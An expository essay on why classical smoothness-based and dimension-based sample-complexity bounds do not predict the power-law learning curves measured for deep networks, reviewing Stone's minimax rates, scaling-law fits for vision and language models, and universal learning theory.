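# Why dimension-based sample-complexity bounds do not predict the learning curves of deep networks

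## Where the input dimension enters the classical bounds

A deep neural network is trained on n inputs paired with their correct outputs, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them or passages of text with the word that came next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs roughly match the correct ones. The goal is a low test error, which is the average error on new inputs from the same source. A learning curve shows the test error as a function of n. A power law fits many of these curves well, as Favero notes in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), even when each input consists of thousands of numbers.

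Classical statistics also has theorems about learning curves. When the relation between input and output is known only to be smooth, the best curve that any method can guarantee gets flatter as the input dimension grows. For inputs the size of a small photograph, the guaranteed decline is too slow for any experiment to detect, yet the curves of real networks fall at a usable pace. This raises the questions of why learning from so few examples is possible and why the exponent in the power law has the value it has. An answer to one need not answer the other.

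### Terms

An input x is a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The target function f is the true relation from input to output, which the learner tries to recover from the training set. A loss function measures each error, for instance as the squared difference between prediction and truth. Real outputs are partly random given the input, so some loss would remain even with unlimited data and a model of unlimited size. This remaining loss is the irreducible loss, and the excess loss is the test loss minus the irreducible loss.

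A learning curve follows a power law if the excess loss after training on n examples is close to C × n^(-α) for some positive constants C and α. On logarithmic axes, such a curve is a straight line with slope -α. The constant α is called the data exponent, and a larger α means faster learning. Halving the excess loss takes four times the data when α = 0.5 and 1,024 times the data when α = 0.1. The sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given excess loss ε. Under a power law it grows as ε^(-1/α) as ε shrinks, so a small α leads to a very large sample complexity.

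### Gaps between neighbours

Suppose the n training inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from the cube [0,1]^d. A smaller cube of side h around a new input somewhere in the middle has volume h^d, so it contains n × h^d training inputs on average. This average reaches one when h = n^(-1/d), which is roughly how large the smaller cube must be to contain the nearest training input.

Halving the gap requires 2^d times as many points, so the dimension is in the exponent. This means twice as many points on a line, four times as many in a square, and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. For the small colour image, the factor is 2^3,072, a number with 925 digits.

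If the target function is Lipschitz, its output changes by at most a fixed multiple L of the change in its input. A learner can then copy the answer of the nearest training input and be wrong by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. Its error therefore shrinks as n^(-1/d), at the same rate as that distance.

Among random points in 3,072 dimensions, the nearest neighbor is almost as far away as a typical point. If a million training inputs are spread over the unit cube, a smaller cube must have a side of 0.9955 to hold one of them on average. Two random points in the unit cube lie about 22.6 apart, and the closest of a million others still lies between 21 and 22 away. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes this as a general effect. As long as the sample grows more slowly than exponentially in the dimension, pairwise distances become almost equal, which hurts the performance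 of methods that rely on telling near from far.

### Bumps of unknown sign

The problem described so far affects only nearest-neighbour prediction, and a more sophisticated learner might do better. A proof that no learner can do much better has to cover every possible method. The standard proof does this by constructing a family of target functions that agree at every training point.

We divide the cube into m^d cells of side 1/m and place in each cell a bump, a function that is zero at the cell's edge and rises towards the middle as steeply as the Lipschitz condition permits. Its height is therefore proportional to 1/m. We then choose the sign of each bump by a coin toss. Every pattern of signs gives a Lipschitz function with the same constant L. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) presents the simplest case, m = 2, with one bump in each of the 2^d quadrants. *Black-Box Assisted Regression*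 (2026) uses the general version with m^d cells in a proof of the same type.

If the training set has at most half as many examples as there are cells, at least half the cells are empty. In an empty cell, the functions with the upward and downward bumps agree on every training example, so any method must return the same prediction for both. Let a be that prediction at a point where the bump has height b. The two possible errors, |a - b| and |a + b|, add up to at least 2b, so the average error over the coin toss is at least b. Averaged over the whole cube and all sign patterns, the error is then at least some constant times 1/m, so at least one pattern has an error that large.

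The argument works as long as m^d is at least 2n, so we can take m close to (2n)^(1/d). The error is then at least a constant times n^(-1/d). The nearest-neighbour rule already achieves this rate, so its exponent is the best possible for a Lipschitz target without noise.

This is a worst-case, or minimax, rate, which is the fastest decay of error that any method can guarantee for every target in a stated class. The argument uses no property of the method, so the rate applies to networks of any depth and any number of parameters. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same point about approximation in general, that no method can avoid this limitation if the only assumption about the target is that it belongs to such a smoothness class.

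### Smoother targets and noisy outputs

Lipschitz continuity is a weak demand, and one might hope that smoother targets are easier. They are, to a degree that the statistician Charles Stone worked out exactly. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, treated the error at a single point, and Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, the error over a whole region. For a target with s derivatives and noisy outputs, the best guaranteed squared error falls as

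n^(-2s/(2s+d)).

Stone's rate comes from the squared height of the largest bump that a learner can miss with n examples. In a function with s bounded derivatives, a bump of width h can have a height of at most order h^s, because a taller one would need too large an s-th derivative. A region of width h holds about n × h^d examples. With noise of fixed size in each output, a learner needs about h^(-2s) examples in that region to detect a bump of height h^s. It therefore misses the bump when n × h^d is smaller than h^(-2s), or equivalently when h is smaller than n^(-1/(2s+d)). Substituting this threshold for h in the squared height, h^(2s), gives Stone's rate.

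Stone's earlier proof uses a single bump of these proportions and shows that every procedure for deciding whether the bump is present has at least a fixed chance of being wrong. Stone also shows that the rate can be attained by fitting a polynomial by least squares to the examples within a distance of order n^(-1/(2s+d)) of the point in question. Because this method's rate matches the lower bound, the exponent is exact for the class. The exponent becomes 2s/d or s/d in papers that leave out the noise or do not square the error. When d is in the thousands and s is small, these versions differ by at most a factor of about two.

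*The Mathematics of AI Winters* inverts the rate to find the largest dimension for which a given number of examples is enough. If all constants are set to one, a typical error of ε requires ε^(-(2s+d)/s) examples. For ε = 0.1, a billion examples suffice up to d = 7 when s = 1 and up to d = 14 when s = 2.

### A 32 by 32 colour image

For d = 3,072 and s = 1 (the Lipschitz case), Stone's exponent is 2/3,074, or about 0.00065. Ten times the data would lower the squared error by 0.15 per cent. More smoothness raises the exponent, but slowly:

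| Derivatives s | Exponent of the squared error | Growth in data that halves the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00065 | 5 × 10^462 |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 3 × 10^231 |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 3 × 10^46 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 84,000 |
| 827 | 0.35 | 7.2 |

Experimenters measure exponents on the order of 0.35 for image classifiers. For smoothness alone to produce an exponent of 0.35, the target would need about 827 bounded derivatives. *Geometric Deep Learning* calls it unrealistic to assume that smoothness grows in proportion to the dimension, and Favero finds the assumption implausible.

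Even a target that smooth would be hard to learn. The rate describes how the error falls as n goes to infinity with d fixed, and the constant in front can be any size. Stone's estimator would have to fit a polynomial of degree 826 in 3,072 variables, which has more than 10^870 coefficients, and the fit is not unique without at least that many examples. An estimator can therefore have the right exponent and still have a learning curve that never starts to fall in practice. Schmidt-Hieber (2017) likewise argues in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* that, under the classical rates, the input dimension in applications of neural networks is so large that even their huge samples come nowhere near making up for it.

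### The classification result

Stone's theorems concern regression, where the output is a number. Machine-learning authors often cite them alongside a result by von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) on classification, where the output is one of two labels. *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* studies classifiers that separate the two classes with a Lipschitz function, and looks for the separating function with the smallest Lipschitz constant. The nearest-neighbour rule is one solution to this problem.

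Their guarantee depends on how much the average of a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 can differ between two samples of n random points from the same distribution. If the largest possible difference is big, a classifier can do well on the training set and poorly elsewhere. Von Luxburg and Bousquet show that this largest difference equals the smallest average distance achievable by pairing each point in one sample with a point in the other. Like the earlier bound, this one depends on the gaps between random points. For d of 3 or more, the difference shrinks as n^(-1/d), and no sharper analysis can improve that rate for this class of functions.

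Favero cites this paper and a textbook for the claim that the exponent of a Lipschitz target is at most 1/d. But the paper's theorem gives only an upper bound on the classifier's test error, equal to the training error plus a term that shrinks as n^(-1/d). This does not rule out another method that does better. The limit on all methods comes from the bumps. Both arguments give the same exponent, which may be why the literature tends to conflate them.

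The same paper contains a less familiar result that matters more for deep networks. If the inputs stay in the same d-dimensional cube but the functions are restricted to weighted sums of distances to chosen points, with a limit on the total weight, the term in the guarantee shrinks as n^(-1/2) for every d, and the dimension affects only the constant. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) draws a similar contrast between Lipschitz functions, which need at least on the order of ε^(-d) examples for an excess loss of ε when d is 2 or more, and linear functions, for which the usual figure is about d/ε². For the small image and ε = 0.1, constants aside, that is 10^3,072 examples against 307,200. A large d makes a task hard when the class of targets is also rich enough to put an independent bump in every cell, but not by itself.

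### Counting contexts in text

Text has no obvious coordinates in which to measure gaps, but the number of possible inputs still grows exponentially with their length. A language model predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, from the m tokens before it. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^m possible contexts. For V = 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10^14 contexts of three tokens, more than ten times the number of tokens in a ten-trillion-token corpus, and about 10^4,699 contexts of 1,000 tokens. If the continuation of one context gave no information about the continuation of any other, a learner would have to see each context before it could predict what follows, just as it needs a sample from a cell to learn the sign of the bump there.

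For functions on a finite set, Stone notes, the optimal rate for the error is n^(-1/2), so the exponent does not depend on the size of the set. The size does affect how large n must be before the error starts to fall. If all contexts were equally likely and unrelated, the learning curve would stay almost flat until n came near V^m, the number of possible contexts, and would fall quickly after that. Digital images are also a finite set. With 256 levels per colour value, there are about 10^7,398 possible images of 32 by 32 pixels. Such a large number of possible inputs makes learning by enumeration hopeless, but it does not imply a small exponent, or any power law over the range of n that experiments can reach.

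### Bounds that count parameters

A second family of classical bounds, often confused with the first, also fails for deep networks. These bounds depend on the capacity of the learner. The best-known measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For neural networks, it typically grows with the number of parameters. The test error is then at most the training error plus a term that grows with capacity and shrinks with the number of examples n. Modern networks often have far more parameters than examples. AlexNet, an image classifier that Schmidt-Hieber mentions, has 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images. For such a network, the extra term is too large for this upper bound to rule anything out. Yet, as Favero recounts, networks that can fit purely random labels still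 do well on new inputs when the labels are real. The n^(-1/d) rates pose a different problem, because they include a lower bound that holds for every method and does not depend on the number of parameters. A better theory of why large networks do not overfit would not change that lower bound.

### What the bounds assume

The lower bound is a theorem, so if a network learns faster than n^(-2s/(2s+d)), its problem either falls outside the theorem's conditions or is easier than the worst case within them. Stone lists the conditions and notes which half of the proof uses each.

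The inputs are independent draws from a distribution with a density, so they fill a d-dimensional volume rather than lying on a thinner set inside it. The half of the proof that limits all methods needs the density to be bounded above, which prevents the examples from piling up in a tiny region. Stone expects that the limit would probably fail where the density goes to infinity, and that faster learning would be possible there. The other half, which shows that a method attains the rate, also needs the density to stay above zero, or some neighbourhoods would have too few examples. The assumption that the inputs occupy a bounded region matters less. A later article on kernel estimates (weighted averages over nearby examples) answers a question from Stone's 1982 paper, *Optimal global rates of convergence*, by proving the same rate with a condition on the moments of the inputs in place of boundedness.

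One condition is that the outputs carry noise whose variance does not shrink to zero. Dropping it changes the exact exponent, but the exponent still depends on the input dimension, because the first bump argument used no noise. Bauer, Devroye and colleagues (2017) study the noise-free problem in *Nonparametric estimation of a function from noiseless observations at random points*, also assuming a smooth target and a density that stays above zero on the whole cube.

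The bounds assume only that the target is smooth, and most of the difficulty comes from assuming so little. The target may vary in every direction of the d-dimensional input space. The sign of the bump in each cell is independent of the signs in the others, which rules out any symmetry that would let a learner infer the target in one region from its values in another. It also rules out a compositional function, one that chains simpler functions of a few inputs each, because such a function could not take arbitrary signs in all m^d cells. According to *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning*, the only ways to avoid the curse of dimensionality are to use a different smoothness class that does not suffer from it or to assume added structure of this kind, in the target or in the set where the data lie.

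The bounds also concern the hardest target in the class at each n. Stone's bump becomes narrower as the sample grows, so the hardest target at a thousand examples is a different function from the hardest at a million. A measured learning curve, by contrast, has the same target and input distribution at every sample size.

Finally, the minimax rate requires no assumption about the learner, because it is the best worst-case rate over all methods. It therefore doesn't determine which exponent a particular architecture reaches with a particular training procedure. A poor method can converge much more slowly than the minimax rate, and a good method can beat it by any margin on a target easier than the worst one.

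## Measured learning curves in vision and language

Researchers have had to measure the exponents of real networks. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu made an early and broad attempt in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using about 50 years of processor time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took random subsets of each training set, each roughly twice the size of the one before, and searched for the network with the lowest held-out error at each size. The learning curve plots these lowest errors against subset size.

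On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the networks did no better than guessing until they had about 25 images per class. From there up to 800 images per class, the share of wrong top predictions fell as n^(-0.309). The language curves were much flatter, with exponents of 0.128 for German-to-English translation, about 0.094 for predicting the next character and 0.066 for predicting the next word. Hestness and colleagues found these exponents puzzlingly small because the theory they compared them with gives 0.5 or 1 for learners of fixed capacity, though the exponents are surprisingly large compared with the 1/d in a rate of n^(-1/d).

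Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made similar measurements on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked on Reddit, and measured cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Cross-entropy fell as n^(-0.095), where n is the number of training tokens. The fit had no term for irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it.

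Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) included such a term in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers on 5 to 500 billion tokens and used the results to choose the size of a model named Chinchilla. Their data exponent was 0.28, three times Kaplan's. A later refit of the same runs gives 0.37.

### How a fit produces an exponent

The irreducible loss acts as a floor that bends the straight line of a power law on logarithmic axes, so the fit has to estimate the floor and the exponent together. Hoffmann and colleagues also varied the number of parameters M, so they fitted

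L = E + A/M^γ + B/n^α,

where E is the irreducible loss. An optimiser adjusts the five constants to bring the logarithm of the predicted loss close to the logarithm of the measured one. The penalty grows as the square of small misses and only linearly for large ones, which keeps a few odd runs from dominating. Because the optimiser can get stuck in a poor solution, the procedure starts it from 4,500 different combinations of constants and keeps the best result.

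Fitting a learning curve can still go wrong in mundane ways. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure and repeated the fit. They obtained E = 1.8172, B = 2085.43 and an exponent α = 0.3658 (standard error about 0.02), compared with the original E = 1.6934, B = 410.7 and α = 0.2849. The original optimiser stopped too early because it averaged the penalties over the runs instead of summing them. The original paper also rounded the exponent to 0.28, which alone raises the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

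### What the floor does to the slope

For a model large enough that A/M^γ vanishes, the excess loss is B/n^α, and on logarithmic axes its slope has size α at every n. The total loss has a local slope of

α × (excess loss / total loss),

which shrinks as the excess becomes a smaller part of the total. The two Chinchilla fits give these values:

| Tokens n | Fit | Excess loss | Total loss | Slope of excess loss | Slope of total loss |
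|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | Refit | 0.458 | 2.276 | 0.366 | 0.074 |
| 10 billion | Original | 0.581 | 2.275 | 0.285 | 0.073 |
| 100 billion | Refit | 0.197 | 2.015 | 0.366 | 0.036 |
| 100 billion | Original | 0.302 | 1.995 | 0.285 | 0.043 |

At 10 billion tokens, a straight line fitted to the total loss gives an exponent of about 0.07, although the excess loss is falling four or five times as steeply. In the same rows, the two fits agree on the total loss and its slope to within about 0.001, yet their data exponents are 0.29 and 0.37, so the total loss constrains the exponent very little. Only the bend of the curve over a wide range of n can distinguish a high floor with a fast decline from a low floor with a slow one.

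Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, compared fits with and without the floor on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using model size in place of n. Leaving out the floor cut the exponent nearly in half and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. They conclude that a correct plot of the total loss on logarithmic axes should be curved, and that the usual straight lines understate how fast the networks improve.

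### Are language exponents small?

*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) puts the scaling exponents of language models at 0.05 to 0.10 and calls the resulting demand for resources unsustainable. It gives the example that, at an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. This range combines exponents for data, parameters and computation. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.095 for data, 0.076 for parameters and 0.050 for computation, so the bottom of the range describes computation rather than sample complexity.

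Succi and colleagues answer the objection that these exponents come from fits without a floor, and that including one brings the exponent nearer one third. They use the local slope of the total loss, which they call the running exponent. Even a small floor lowers it from one third to between 0.05 and 0.10 well before n reaches the size of a modern training set. They estimate that a floor of one per cent of the loss at n = 1 becomes the larger part of the loss once n passes about a million. The Chinchilla fits support them on this point. In both fits, the floor exceeds the data term beyond about 230 million tokens, and every run in that study used at least 5 billion.

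The slope of the total loss is small where large models operate, but the claim about halving the loss does not hold under the fitted formula. In the refit, the total loss at 10 billion tokens is 2.276, and half of that is 1.138, which is below the floor of 1.817. A constant slope of 0.074 would mean that about 12,000 times the data halves the loss, but under the fitted formula no amount of data does. On any task with a floor, the slope of the total loss tends to zero for every learner, even one whose excess loss falls as fast as 1/n, so it is a poor measure of how quickly a network learns. It is more useful for judging how much extra data would lower the total loss. Going from 10 to 100 billion tokens lowers the total loss by 11 per cent, while the excess falls by 57 per cent.

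The classical rates describe the distance between the learner's answer and the target function, so they should be compared with the excess loss. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the excess loss of current language models falls with data at an exponent of one third, which they attribute to the softmax function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Halving the excess loss would then take 2^3 = 8 times as much data. They put the exponent for computation at one sixth when model and data grow together in the best proportion, so the same halving would take 2^6 = 64 times as much computation.

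The evidence that the exponent is exactly one third is weaker than the good fits suggest. Liu and Gore fix the exponent at one third in their main fits to the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer runs (the last published by Li and colleagues in 2025) and adjust only the coefficients. A close fit then shows that the runs are compatible with one third, but other values may fit as well. When they let the exponent vary for four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37, but they fitted loss against training time, not the number of examples. Others who fitted the same formula with a free exponent got 0.37 on the Chinchilla runs and 0.24 on the Farseer runs. With an exponent of 0.24, halving the excess loss takes 18 times the data.

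### Model size as a second bottleneck

A network of fixed size stops improving when it runs out of capacity, which sets a second lower limit on its loss. In the Chinchilla refit, a model with a billion parameters has an extra loss of 0.36 however much text it is trained on. Hestness and colleagues observed the plateau directly in speech recognition, where a network of 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of audio and one of 6 million at around 860 hours.

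How the loss approaches its plateau depends on whether data or parameters are scarce. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) trained networks of about 1,000 parameters on far more examples than that. The loss approached each network's own plateau with an exponent of 1, regardless of the data set or architecture. With so few parameters, the training set almost determines the solution, leaving only sampling noise, whose variance falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The exponent does not depend on the input dimension. It describes how fast a small network approaches the lowest loss it can reach, which may still be high.

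The fitted exponent can therefore differ by more than a factor of two on the same data. In the translation experiments, two networks of fixed size had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 when the fit included a plateau. A curve fitted without a plateau to the best network at each training-set size n had an exponent of 0.128.

Fitting data and model size together is supposed to separate the two effects, but it introduces a choice of formula. The sum that Hoffmann and colleagues used implies that the benefit of more data does not depend on model size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on the Farseer runs by estimating how the benefit of one resource changes with the other. Under the sum, that change would be zero everywhere. They found it to be non-zero across the whole grid, and mostly of the sign that makes growing both together better than the sum predicts. They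 propose

L = E + (A/M^γ + B/n^β)^k,

which reduces to the older formula when k = 1. For a very large model, the excess loss then falls with the exponent k × β.

On the Farseer runs, the older formula gives a data exponent of 0.24, while the coupled formula gives k = 0.41 and β = 0.39, whose product is an exponent of 0.16. On a grid of 134 runs that Videau and colleagues trained at Meta, switching to the coupled formula lowers the exponent from 0.31 to 0.20. The coupled formula also better predicted three runs well beyond the Meta grid, with an average error of 0.7 per cent, against 5.2 per cent for the older formula. On the original Chinchilla runs, however, k is much closer to 1 and the two formulas do about equally well.

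Barkeshli and colleagues instead dropped the joint formula and fitted a separate curve of loss against n for each model size in the Chinchilla data. They found exponents of roughly 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after removing two outliers. The separate curves match the Chinchilla runs more closely than the joint formula does, as expected, because they have many more adjustable constants. Their own two-layer transformers, with a context of 100 tokens, gave exponents of 0.48 to 0.55 on educational web text.

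### Repeated data and short ranges

Sample complexity counts distinct examples, but the n in a published curve may count something else. In Kaplan's experiments, n was the size of the data set, and the networks could train on it many times. A run of standard length processed 131 billion tokens, almost six times the full data set, unless the test loss stopped improving earlier. In the later language experiments, each token usually appears once, so n also measures how long training lasted. Such a curve cannot show whether the loss fell because of the extra examples or the extra training steps, though Liu and Gore suspect the steps. If a run repeats text and n counts every token processed, the curve flattens because repeated text helps less than new text would, which is unrelated to the task.

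This difference may explain part of the gap between Kaplan's exponent and the later ones. Extended down to 22 million tokens, the Chinchilla refit would have a total-loss slope of 0.26 there, falling to 0.06 at 23 billion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues saw a straight line over that range. A network that can reread a small data set learns more from it, which would improve performance at the small end and straighten the curve. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in their text and tokens.

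The length of the measured range matters just as much. The power law on ImageNet spans 25 to 800 images per class, a factor of 32, over which an exponent of 0.309 lowers the error about threefold. Language runs span a wider range but never reach the irreducible loss. In the coupled fits to the Farseer runs, the estimated irreducible loss falls from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not believe the true value is so close to zero. An irreducible loss cannot be distinguished from a slowly decaying term until the loss saturates, and it did not saturate in any of their runs.

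Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the fitted constants can vary without matching the data less well. They applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of language runs, then searched for other constants that fit each set at least as well. At 300 times the largest training computation, the most and least optimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. Some of that spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits missed the best possible match by 2 to 180 per cent. But on artificial data, two fits proved to be within one per cent of the best still differed by a factor of 75. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers and found that many omit details needed to replicate them. There is therefore little reason to trust the second decimal place of a data exponent, even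 when its standard error looks small.

### The choice of error measure

The same networks can have different exponents for different measures of error. On ImageNet, Hestness and colleagues found exponents of 0.309 for the share of wrong first guesses, 0.35 for cross-entropy and 0.488 for the share of images whose correct label was missing from the five best guesses. Halving the error takes about nine times the data by the first measure and about four times by the last. Classification error changes only when the ranking of the labels changes, whereas cross-entropy also falls when a network becomes more confident in an answer it already had right. There is no general rule for converting between the exponents for classification error and cross-entropy. The exponent for squared error, however, is exactly twice the exponent for its square root.

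Excess cross-entropy is a reasonable quantity to compare with Stone's rate because, close to the target, it behaves roughly like a squared error in the predicted probabilities.

### The exponents beside the bound

The last column of the table below gives Stone's exponent for a Lipschitz target, 2/(2+d). For ImageNet, d is 150,528, assuming the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. A language model receives each token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, all zero except one. For text, d is the total length of these lists over only ten tokens of context, assuming a vocabulary of at least 10,000 items, or 98 for the character model. Longer contexts would make the exponents even smaller. Stone's theorem applies to inputs that fill a volume, which these lists do not, so the text values show what the formula would give and are not proven limits.

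| Source | Data and range of n | Networks | Quantity fitted | Measured exponent | From input dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | ImageNet, 25 to 800 images per class | ResNets | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 0.000013 |
| Same | Same | Same | Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 0.000013 |
| Same | Same | Same | Label not in top five | 0.488 | 0.000013 |
| Same | German to English, up to 4.5 million sentences | Recurrent, with attention | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | below 0.00002 |
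| Same | Billion Word text, 0.1 to 40 per cent, words | Recurrent | Total cross-entropy | 0.066 | 0.00002 |
| Same | Billion Word text, 0.01 to 4 per cent, characters | Recurrent | Total cross-entropy | 0.094 to 0.095 | 0.002 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | WebText2, 22 million to 23 billion tokens | Transformers | Total cross-entropy | 0.095 | below 0.00002 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues; refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla runs, 5 to 500 billion tokens | Transformers | Excess cross-entropy | 0.28; refit 0.37 | below 0.00002 |
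| Barkeshli and colleagues | Chinchilla runs, one fit per model size | Transformers | Excess cross-entropy | 0.3 to 0.6 | below 0.00002 |
| Same | FineWeb-edu | Two-layer transformers | Excess cross-entropy | 0.48 to 0.55 | below 0.00002 |
| Videau and colleagues | Farseer runs, 1 to 512 billion tokens | Transformers | Excess cross-entropy | 0.24; coupled 0.16 | below 0.00002 |
| Same | Meta grid, 316 million to 316 billion tokens | Transformers | Excess cross-entropy | 0.31; coupled 0.20 | below 0.00002 |

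The image figures date from 2017 and come from a single architecture. Bahri and colleagues later trained other convolutional networks on several standard image datasets and found that the exponent varies by dataset.

For language, estimates of the exponent range from 0.066 to about 0.6, a factor of nine, depending on disputed choices of floor and formula. The gap between these estimates and the values in the last column, which come from the input dimension, is much larger. The lowest estimate, 0.066 for words, comes from a fit without a floor, and subtracting one would raise it. It is still more than 3,000 times the value from the input dimension, 0.00002. Halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much data at an exponent of 0.066, and 2^50,000 times as much at 0.00002. The smallest gap in the table is a factor of more than 40, for the character model, which has a context of only ten characters.

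## The view that worst-case bounds do not predict single learning curves

The measured exponents do not contradict the classical rate, because a learning curve shows the error on a single target as the sample size n grows. The classical rate describes the error on whichever target is hardest at each n, and that target changes with n.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) raise this objection against worst-case learning theory in general in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. They point out that to observe a worst-case rate, an experimenter would have to measure learning curves on many data sources and keep only the largest error at each sample size n. Even if for every n some target has an error of at least R(n), that target may change with n, so the error on each fixed target can still eventually fall far below R(n).

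### One unseen input

Suppose a learner knows the correct label of every possible input except one, which occurs with probability p. The learner mislabels that input until it appears in training. All n training draws miss the input with probability (1-p)^n, and a test draw hits it with probability p, so the expected error is p(1-p)^n. This error falls exponentially as n grows for any fixed p, but the largest error over all p at a given n is about 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718, and occurs at p = 1/(n+1).

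| Examples n | Error for p = 0.01 | Error for p = 0.001 | Error for p = 0.0001 | Largest error over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.00090 | 0.000099 | 0.0037 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^-7 | 0.00037 | 0.000090 | 0.00037 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10^-46 | 5 × 10^-8 | 0.000037 | 0.000037 |

For each p, the error falls exponentially with n and is close to zero once n is several times larger than 1/p. The largest error over all p falls only tenfold for every tenfold increase in n, because the p that gives the largest error shrinks as n grows. No single value of p produces that slow decline. One unseen input therefore does not model a power-law learning curve, but *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) shows that a sum over infinitely many inputs of unequal probability can produce one.

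### Three possible rates

Bousquet and colleagues developed a general theory of learning curves for fixed distributions. The labels are 0 or 1 and have no noise, and the learner knows a class that contains classifiers with error arbitrarily close to zero. The class is learnable at rate R if a single algorithm has, on every distribution that fits the class, an expected error of at most C × R(cn) for every sample size n, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. The older worst-case theory does not let the constants vary with the distribution, and its best guarantee is either proportional to 1/n, when the VC dimension is finite, or does not fall to zero.

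If the constants may depend on the data distribution, every class of at least three classifiers has one of three optimal learning rates. Some classes are learnable at the exponential rate e^(-n), where n is the sample size, and others at 1/n but no faster. The remaining classes have arbitrarily slow rates. For any algorithm and any curve that falls to zero, however slowly, some distribution keeps the algorithm's error above that curve at infinitely many sample sizes.

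Two guessing games determine which rate a class has. In the first, an adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals a true label that must be consistent with some classifier in the class. If the learner has a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes against any adversary, the rate is exponential. If the adversary can force a mistake in every round, the rate is 1/n or slower. The second game separates 1/n from arbitrarily slow rates. It uses a batch of inputs that grows each round, and the learner only has to rule out one pattern of labels for the batch.

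Threshold rules, which label a number 1 if it is at least t, are a simple example. If inputs and thresholds are whole numbers from 1 upwards, a single input with label 1 leaves only finitely many possible thresholds, and the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples n. On the real line, another threshold always fits between two different inputs, and the best rate is 1/n. The same contrast appears in d dimensions for rules that separate the two labels with a flat boundary. Their best rate is 1/n when the inputs can be any points in space. When the inputs have whole-number coordinates and the rule gives each coordinate a positive weight, the best rate is exponential for every d, and d affects only the constants.

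These rates are hard to match with measured curves. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to noisy labels, where the excess error can fall exponentially, slower than exponentially by an arbitrarily small margin, faster than n^(-1/2) by an arbitrarily small margin, or arbitrarily slowly. On ImageNet, the share of wrong first guesses fell as n^(-0.309), which is slower than n^(-1/2). If the two-label theory carries over to 1,000 classes, the relevant class of functions may allow arbitrarily slow rates, the experiments may have stopped before the final decline began, or the networks may learn more slowly than the best possible method.

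Networks may well learn more slowly than the best method, because reducing the training error does not guarantee the best rate. Bousquet and colleagues construct a class that one algorithm learns exponentially fast and another learns arbitrarily slowly, even though the second also fits every training set perfectly. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found that when learners simply minimise the training error on noisy labels, their excess error falls at one of three rates: exponentially, faster than n^(-1/2), or arbitrarily slowly.

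For numerical outputs, rates are no longer limited to the short list. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with $Q$-Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work on noise-free regression that found infinitely many possible rates when the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and truth. The theory therefore allows small exponents, but it does not determine the exponent for any particular task.

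### Fixed targets that are still hard

Holding the target fixed does not always make learning faster. With a threshold on the real line, n examples leave a gap of about 1/n between the nearest inputs on either side, and any method has to guess where in the gap the threshold lies. In *Strong Minimax Lower Bounds for Learning*, Antos and Lugosi (1998) proved lower bounds for fixed targets when learning half-spaces, balls and some neural networks. For any sequence of learning methods, there is a single distribution and target on which the expected error exceeds a constant times k/n at infinitely many sample sizes, where k is the number of parameters. For the simplest class they studied, the lower bound is within a factor of two of the worst-case guarantee.

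The smoothness classes in Stone's theorem have the same property, which is a serious difficulty for the view. A single target can contain bumps of every size. To build one, we choose a rapidly growing sequence of sample sizes, assign each a separate region of the cube, and fill that region with bumps just small enough for a learner to miss at that sample size. If the sample sizes grow fast enough, the regions can shrink very slowly in comparison. So for every method there is a fixed target on which its error comes arbitrarily close to Stone's rate at infinitely many sample sizes, in classification as well as regression.

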